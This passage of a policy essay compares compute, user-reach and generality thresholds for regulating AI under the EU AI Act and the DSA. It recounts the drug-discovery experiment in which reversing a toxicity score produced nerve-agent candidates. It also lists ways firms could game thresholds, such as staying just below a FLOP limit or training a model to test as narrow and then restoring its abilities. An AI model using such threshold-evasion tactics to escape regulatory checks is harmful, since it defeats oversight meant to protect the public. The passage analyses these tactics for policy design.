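Rules based on computing power can also apply earlier, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The number of users becomes clear only after release, and many harmful effects only years later. This delay may be tolerable for a feed that gradually wastes people's time, because the company can change the score once it has evidence of the problem. It is less tolerable for a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon, because one user might be enough to cause a disaster, and a threshold of 45 million users would not protect against that.

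### The case against relying on it

The simplest objection to basing rules on generality is that narrow systems can do great harm. Feeds are one example, although the evidence on how much harm they do is mixed. Drug discovery provides a clearer one. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues describe a model that normally proposed new medicines and was penalised for toxic ones. As a test, they changed the score to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be even more toxic.

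Nobody made the molecules, and making a nerve agent takes much more than a formula. Still, the experiment shows that a small change to one objective can make a useful specialised model dangerous. A test for either generality or reach would miss this model, because it could not do unrelated tasks such as writing an email and had only a handful of users.

Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A firm could stop training at 9 × 10²² FLOP, or describe a broad model as a specialised one. Computing power also becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve, because developers can get the same performance from fewer operations. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the systemic-risk threshold when necessary, but this helps only if the Commission acts quickly enough.

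Testing models directly would reduce this problem but not remove it. A developer could train a model to recommend products until it did badly on general tests, have it classified as narrow, and then restore the lost abilities, much as Kuaishou's researchers did, though not to evade rules. Regulators would therefore have to check what a model could do after modest retraining, and test it again after major updates.

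Companies can also game rules based on reach, by counting visitors favourably when they report their own user numbers or by splitting one service into several smaller ones. But outsiders can often estimate an audience from surveys, app downloads and internet traffic, whereas they can rarely observe how much computing power a company used in training.

### The case for using both

The two triggers catch different dangers, so there is little reason to choose between them. For ChatGPT, the AI Act deals with what the models might enable, such as attacks on computer systems, which are a risk even if few people use the models. The DSA deals with what the service does to its many users, such as spreading false information about an election. A service could be harmful even if its model is safe, and a thief could misuse the model behind a service that treats its users well.

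Using both laws makes more work for a company, which may have to produce two risk assessments for one product and answer to two sets of rules. Recital 118 reduces this duplication. A state that already had rules for frontier models and for children's feeds could do the same by letting a company submit one report, as long as it covered both the model's abilities and the feed's effects.

The two triggers together would still miss the drug-discovery model, which was neither general nor widely used. Covering it would take a rule about dangerous abilities in particular fields. Such a rule could require companies that design new molecules to control who can use their software and who can change its score. Regulators would have to know which fields are dangerous, so the rule would work best for risks that experts already understand, such as chemical weapons.
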